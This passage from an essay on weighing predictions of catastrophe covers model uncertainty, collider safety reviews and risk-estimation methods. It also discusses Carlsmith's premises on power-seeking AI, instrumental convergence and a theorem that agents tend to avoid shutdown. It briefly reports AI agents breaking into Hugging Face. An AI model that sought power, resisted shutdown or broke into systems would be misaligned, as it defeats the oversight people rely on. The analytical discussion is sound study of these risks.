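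Thorstad doubts that the danger will fall so far. Toby Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad finds no explanation of how greater wisdom would reduce risk so much. Leopold Aschenbrenner has a more detailed model, in which richer societies spend more on safety. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, while most people who give high estimates of risk worry about technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a system for steering asteroids away from the Earth could steer one towards it.

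Even a small chance that the danger will fall makes a large difference, though. Suppose there is a 10% chance of the two-century version and a 90% chance that the risk stays at 20%. The biological program then costs about $15 per year of life instead of $250, which is well below Thorstad's benchmark. With a 1% chance, it costs about $96, almost equal to the benchmark. Neither probability is small enough to make the charge of fanaticism very convincing, but nobody has good evidence for choosing between them.

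### What a distant date changes

Distance in time can legitimately weaken an argument, because the prediction is more likely to be wrong and an action taken now is less likely to make a lasting difference. But people who suffer in the year 2500 will suffer as much as people do now, so the time test shouldn't treat a harm as small just because it is distant.

Keeping the two questions apart also prevents double counting. Suppose someone warns that a change will kill a million people in 200 years. An analyst judges from the evidence that there is a one in ten chance that the warning is right and that acting now would save them, so acting would save an expected 100,000 lives. If the analyst then applies a 3% annual discount rate, the figure falls to 271. This second reduction either counts the same uncertainty again or assumes that later people matter less, and the analyst should say which.

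The allowance for uncertainty should also vary with the claim. It can be small for the decay of plutonium waste, which is predictable for thousands of years, though it is harder to predict who might dig the waste up. It should be large for a population forecast for 2300, and larger still for claims about what would benefit people thousands of years from now, since their values may differ greatly from ours.

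On this reading, Murphy's calculation about boiling oceans still gives little reason to act today, but only because there are centuries to respond, not because people alive in four hundred years matter less. Melting ice sheets are more urgent because later generations can't quickly undo the damage.

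## How much proof to demand

Someone who gives future people full weight can still object that the theory and limits tests require too much proof. A new danger may have no well-supported theory and no measured limits only because nobody has studied it for long. If the harm is irreversible, better evidence may come too late to prevent it.

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the Cambridge philosopher Price (2023) argues that the worse a potential harm is, the less likely it needs to be before people take it seriously. Price borrows an illustration from Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

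His main example is the space shuttle Challenger. In January 1986, engineers at the company that supplied its booster seals warned that the seals could fail in freezing weather. NASA officials objected to the warning, the company's managers overruled the engineers, and seven people died. NASA's managers had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of disaster, but its engineers told the physicist Richard Feynman that it was about 1 in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

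The astronomer Carl Sagan seemingly took the opposite view, that apocalyptic predictions require "higher standards of evidence" than claims with lower stakes. Ngo likewise wanted exceptional evidence for Christiano's story about AI. Sagan's rule makes sense for deciding whether to believe a prediction, and Price's for deciding whether to look into it.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

A very low estimate of risk can be less reassuring than it looks. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety study gives the probability of a disaster on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

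P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

where the upright bar means "given". Suppose a study puts the risk at one in a billion. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the study has a serious flaw, and if it does, the risk is 1 in 10,000. The first term is then about one in a billion and the second is one in ten million. The total is about 100 times the study's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Refining the study's estimate to one in a trillion would hardly change the total.

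Risk analysts usually distinguish uncertainty about a model from uncertainty about its parameters, the numbers that go into it. Ord and colleagues find this too crude because it misses mistakes in calculation and failures of the underlying theory, so they separate errors of theory, model and calculation. "Model uncertainty" here covers all three. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20–40 million years old rested on an incomplete theory, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, so the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4–8. Murphy's slip over waste heat and Freitas's use of the wrong weight were errors of calculation. An argument can therefore pass the theory test and still give a badly wrong number.

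A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is not especially pessimistic. One analysis of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every paper received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on getting the arithmetic right.

A second, independent argument helps much more than a refinement of the first. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million, and the total risk in the example falls almost to the original 1 in a billion. But few arguments are fully independent, since experts in the same field tend to share assumptions.

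The formula also lowers very high estimates. Suppose an argument implies a 90% chance that civilization will collapse, but the argument is only 50% likely to be sound. If the chance of collapse is 1% when the argument is unsound, the overall chance is about 45%. When a warning fails the theory test, the probability of the danger returns to what it was without that argument, which may be low but isn't zero.

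### Collider safety reviews

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State began operating in 2000. Some people feared that it might create a strangelet, a clump of hypothetical matter that could convert the Earth into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have always caused similar collisions, many of them more energetic, and that the Moon and stars are still there. One influential version of this argument put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation.

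That argument had about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues calculate that even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere, over a million times the estimated risk. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in how the argument used the Earth's survival as evidence of safety. That evidence is weak because nobody could have observed the outcome if such a disaster had destroyed the Earth.

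After correcting for this flaw, Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk at less than one in a trillion per year. The flaw had not hidden any danger. Most mistakes in a safety study don't mean that the experiment is deadly, so the risk of catastrophe when a study is flawed may be very small. That risk is also the hardest number in the formula to estimate.

The physicist Adrian Kent had criticized the reviewers for a different reason. In *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, Kent (2026) recalls that in 2000 many colleagues resisted the idea that a risk's size matters as well as its probability. Even an upper bound of 2 in 100,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth allows for about 100,000 expected deaths among people now alive. The true risk may have been far lower, but the argument had not ruled out an unacceptable one.

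Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, which started up near Geneva in 2008, might make a black hole. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered with three arguments, each of which applies if the one before it fails. According to theory, tiny black holes evaporate at once. If they don't, they should keep an electric charge, so the Earth would already have captured charged ones made by cosmic rays, with no ill effects. If they are stable and uncharged, any that could quickly consume the Earth would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

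*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that physicists have published no odds for such a disaster, but that Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference. We learn little from a number that small, because the chance that the reasoning behind it is wrong must be vastly greater.

Ord and colleagues admired the three-part argument but did not think it should settle the question. If people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths and the argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster if it is flawed has to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without further argument. But a disaster would require unknown physics that endangers the Earth yet has left every star we can see intact, so a figure well below 0.15% seems defensible.

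### How researchers estimate existential risks

Few dangers have had as much technical scrutiny as colliders. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024) reviewed 67 published estimates covering 13 kinds of hazard and judged each method on rigor, treatment of uncertainty, ease of use and value to policymakers.

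| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Doomsday argument | Infers how long humanity will last from our position in its history | Small changes in assumptions give very different answers |
| Past frequencies and simple models | Extends the record of smaller or related events | The record omits disasters that would have left no observers, and conditions change |
| Fault trees and Bayesian networks | Split a disaster into linked causes and give each a probability | They need detailed knowledge of the system |
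| Adapted scientific models | Push climate, epidemic or asteroid models to extremes | Most of the models have a different purpose |
| Individual judgment | One expert gives a number | Experts are often overconfident and rarely show their reasoning |
| Surveys | Combine many experts' answers | Experts can share the same biases |

About 45% of the sources relied at least partly on opinion, including every source on AI. Methods that relied more on mathematics did not always produce similar estimates. Two teams used the same simple model to estimate the risk of a pandemic from influenza research, and their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million. Estimates from different versions of the doomsday argument range from a 20% chance that humanity won't survive the next century to less than a 2.5% chance that it won't survive another 5,100 years.

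Beard and colleagues found no single best method, but they complain that researchers keep citing poor estimates when better ones exist. They recommend more use of the Delphi technique, in which experts give anonymous estimates, read each other's reasons and then revise their estimates. They also report that a few hours of training can teach most people to judge their own uncertainty reliably, but few people who published estimates mention having had this training.

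### Carlsmith's six premises

Breaking a prediction into steps at least shows how its probability was calculated. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) considers whether AI systems that seek power will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He gives each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true, then multiplies the probabilities.

| Premise | Probability | Running total |
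|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands power | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
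| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith called his estimate highly unstable. Adding ten percentage points to the probability of each of the first five premises raises it to 12%, and subtracting ten lowers it to less than 2%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to over 10%. When other researchers scored the same premises, their totals ranged from 0.00002% (David Thorstad) to more than 77% (Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher).

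Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky think this method makes disasters look too unlikely. People seldom give any step a probability near 100%, even when the earlier steps make it almost certain, so a long enough list can make anything seem improbable. Six steps at 80% each come to only 26%. In 2015 the statistician Nate Silver imagined six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each, and got about a 2% chance of a win, but Trump won the nomination. Silver's equal odds ignored that a candidate who has cleared several hurdles is usually more likely to clear the next one. Carlsmith's method allows for such connections, but people may still adjust too little for them. His six premises describe only one route to catastrophe, so other routes would add to the total probability.

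People also often make the opposite mistake of finding a detailed story more believable than a vague one, although each extra detail can only make it less likely. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps corrects for this. One way to check for either bias is to list what would have to happen for things to go well, multiply those probabilities, and see whether the two results add up to about 100%.

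Thorstad also disputes the reasoning behind the fourth premise. Many people defend it with *instrumental convergence*, the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will seek it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies that the argument needs the much stronger claim that AI systems would want power badly enough to disempower humanity for it. Money would help him with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he has other values too.

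He then examines a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who considered all the ways of reassigning rewards among the possible outcomes in a simple model. They found that most of these favor keeping options open, which usually means avoiding shutdown. Thorstad answers that training shapes a system's values, so developers don't choose them at random from these possibilities. He also shows that if the single "off" state were replaced by a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, the same theorem would imply that most reassignments favor entering that network and never leaving.

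This is a good reply to the theorem, but Thorstad has less evidence that training will produce safe values. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to find a cancer cure faster, and it refused on moral grounds. A chatbot's answer is a poor guide to what a more capable system would do. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which suggests that training can leave a system willing to do serious wrong, although a break-in is far less serious than disempowering humanity.

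A premise can be true even if an argument for it fails. If Thorstad persuades someone to lower their probability for the fourth premise from 65% to 20%, their overall probability would still be about 1.6%.

### Speculative and established risks

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor don't think policymakers should rely on numbers like these at all. They call a risk speculative if the true risk might be zero and further research could settle the question. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid 2024 YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but more observations soon all but ruled out an impact. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast such risks with nuclear war, where the uncertainty comes mainly from events that haven't happened yet. They regard catastrophic AI misalignment, in which systems pursue goals their makers didn't intend, as speculative.

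"AI as Normal Technology" argues that a sound probability estimate needs either a record of similar events, as in car insurance, or a precise model, as in poker. It finds neither for AI catastrophe, so it rejects cost-benefit calculations based on the probability of catastrophe. It favors reducing the uncertainty and choosing policies that help in many possible futures.

The AI Futures Project replies that no clear line separates the two kinds of risk. Forecasters also disagree about nuclear war. The middle half of estimates on the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 between 16% and 40%. Two groups of skilled forecasters differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in one. An unknown fact could settle either question, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan or whether future AI will pursue goals of its own.

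The group also argues that ignoring speculative risks would be a mistake even if the line were clear. In early March 2020, some people dismissed the new coronavirus because a global pandemic still depended on unproven assumptions. The group admits that other scares, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, came to nothing, but says great uncertainty is no reason to act as if something were safe.

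The coronavirus would have passed all three tests, so it is a weak example of a danger that strict tests would have missed. The threat was weeks away, epidemiologists understood how such viruses spread, and immunity would not slow it until a great many people had been infected. The people who dismissed it were relying instead on the fact that most outbreaks stay small.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that research is especially valuable when it could show that a risk is zero. Astronomers responded to the asteroid 2024 YR4 with more observations and didn't have to launch a spacecraft. But they knew they would have an answer years before the possible impact in 2032, and nobody can promise that research on AI risk will give an answer in time.

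There is also a reason poorly understood dangers often cause the most concern. Ben Garfinkel, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as bgarfinkel, suggests that many risks seem at first to have about a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, and that closer study would usually make people less worried. Suppose study has a 90% chance of lowering the estimate to 1% and a 10% chance of raising it to 91%. The average is still 10%, so anyone who can't do the study has no reason to lower the estimate. People can therefore be right to worry most about AI even if they would probably worry less once they understood it better.

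The disagreement may also be more open to evidence than it sounds. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to compare arguments about AI from a popular podcast. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists differed mainly about causes and forecasts, and seldom about current facts.

### Pascal's mugging

If a large enough harm can make up for a low probability, someone could exploit this by inventing an enormous harm. Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands $5 and threatens to use magical powers to kill 10³⁰ people if you refuse. Even if you put the chance of this at 1 in 10²⁰, the expected loss is ten billion lives. If you lower the probability, the stranger can name a bigger number. Weitzman's theorem has the same structure, because its outcomes get worse faster than they get less likely.

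Ord and colleagues discuss a milder version of the problem, in which nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They answer that, with no plausible mechanism, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two possibilities cancel. This answer works for the pencil but less well for the stranger, because even a slight difference between the two probabilities can decide the matter when multiplied by 10³⁰.

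Robin Hanson proposed a rule that deals with the threat more directly. Very few people can ever decide the fate of 10³⁰ others, so the probability that you are one of them should fall in proportion to the number. The stranger then gains nothing by naming a bigger number. Another approach is to ignore probabilities below some cutoff, such as one in a million. But people would then ignore a thousand separate dangers just below the cutoff, even though together they add up to a risk of nearly 1 in 1,000.

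Kent suggests that before such a calculation affects a decision, people should be confident of a minimum probability and a maximum impact. He also suggests looking for other possibilities with an equal or larger expected effect, since a stranger's threat is only one of countless equally strange stories. He applies these checks to his own proposal for more research on physics beyond quantum theory, which he thinks has about a 1% chance of leading to much more powerful computing in the medium term. He admits he doesn't have definitive answers.

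Price replies that Pascal's mugging has little to do with AI, because many experts give probabilities that are far from tiny. Carlsmith's 5% is not tiny, but Thorstad's 0.00002% is much closer to the kind of probability that the objection is about. Whether the objection applies therefore depends on whose estimate is right.

### Belief, study and action

The stakes affect what people should do about a danger, but they don't make the danger more likely. To say that a disaster will probably happen, someone needs evidence that puts its chance above 50%, however terrible it would be. Preventive action can be worthwhile at much lower probabilities. If an action costs C and would prevent a fraction f of a harm L, it is worth taking when the probability of the harm is greater than

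C / (f × L)

Suppose the harm would cost $100 trillion, a little less than the world produces in a year. The figures for each response are invented:

| Response | Cost | Share of the harm it would prevent, on average | Worthwhile if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study the danger | $10 million | 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Set up monitoring and emergency supplies | $10 billion | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
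| Transform a major industry | $5 trillion | 50% | 1 in 10 |

Weak evidence could justify a study but not a transformation of industry. The more harm a precaution would do, the stronger the evidence it needs. Forced sterilization and an end to food aid would have needed overwhelming evidence, if any could justify them, and Ehrlich's case for famine was weak. A ban on making mirror bacteria needs much less evidence, because chemists would lose little and governments could lift the ban if the danger proved unreal.

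Many imaginable disasters would pass the low threshold for study, and studying 10,000 of them at $10 million each would cost $100 billion. Funders have to choose, and they can use the theory and limits tests to help rank the candidates without dismissing any for good. They can also use the tests to help decide what to study first. For mirror bacteria, that is how immune systems respond to mirror molecules on their own, and for AI, it is whether training reliably produces systems that let people shut them down.
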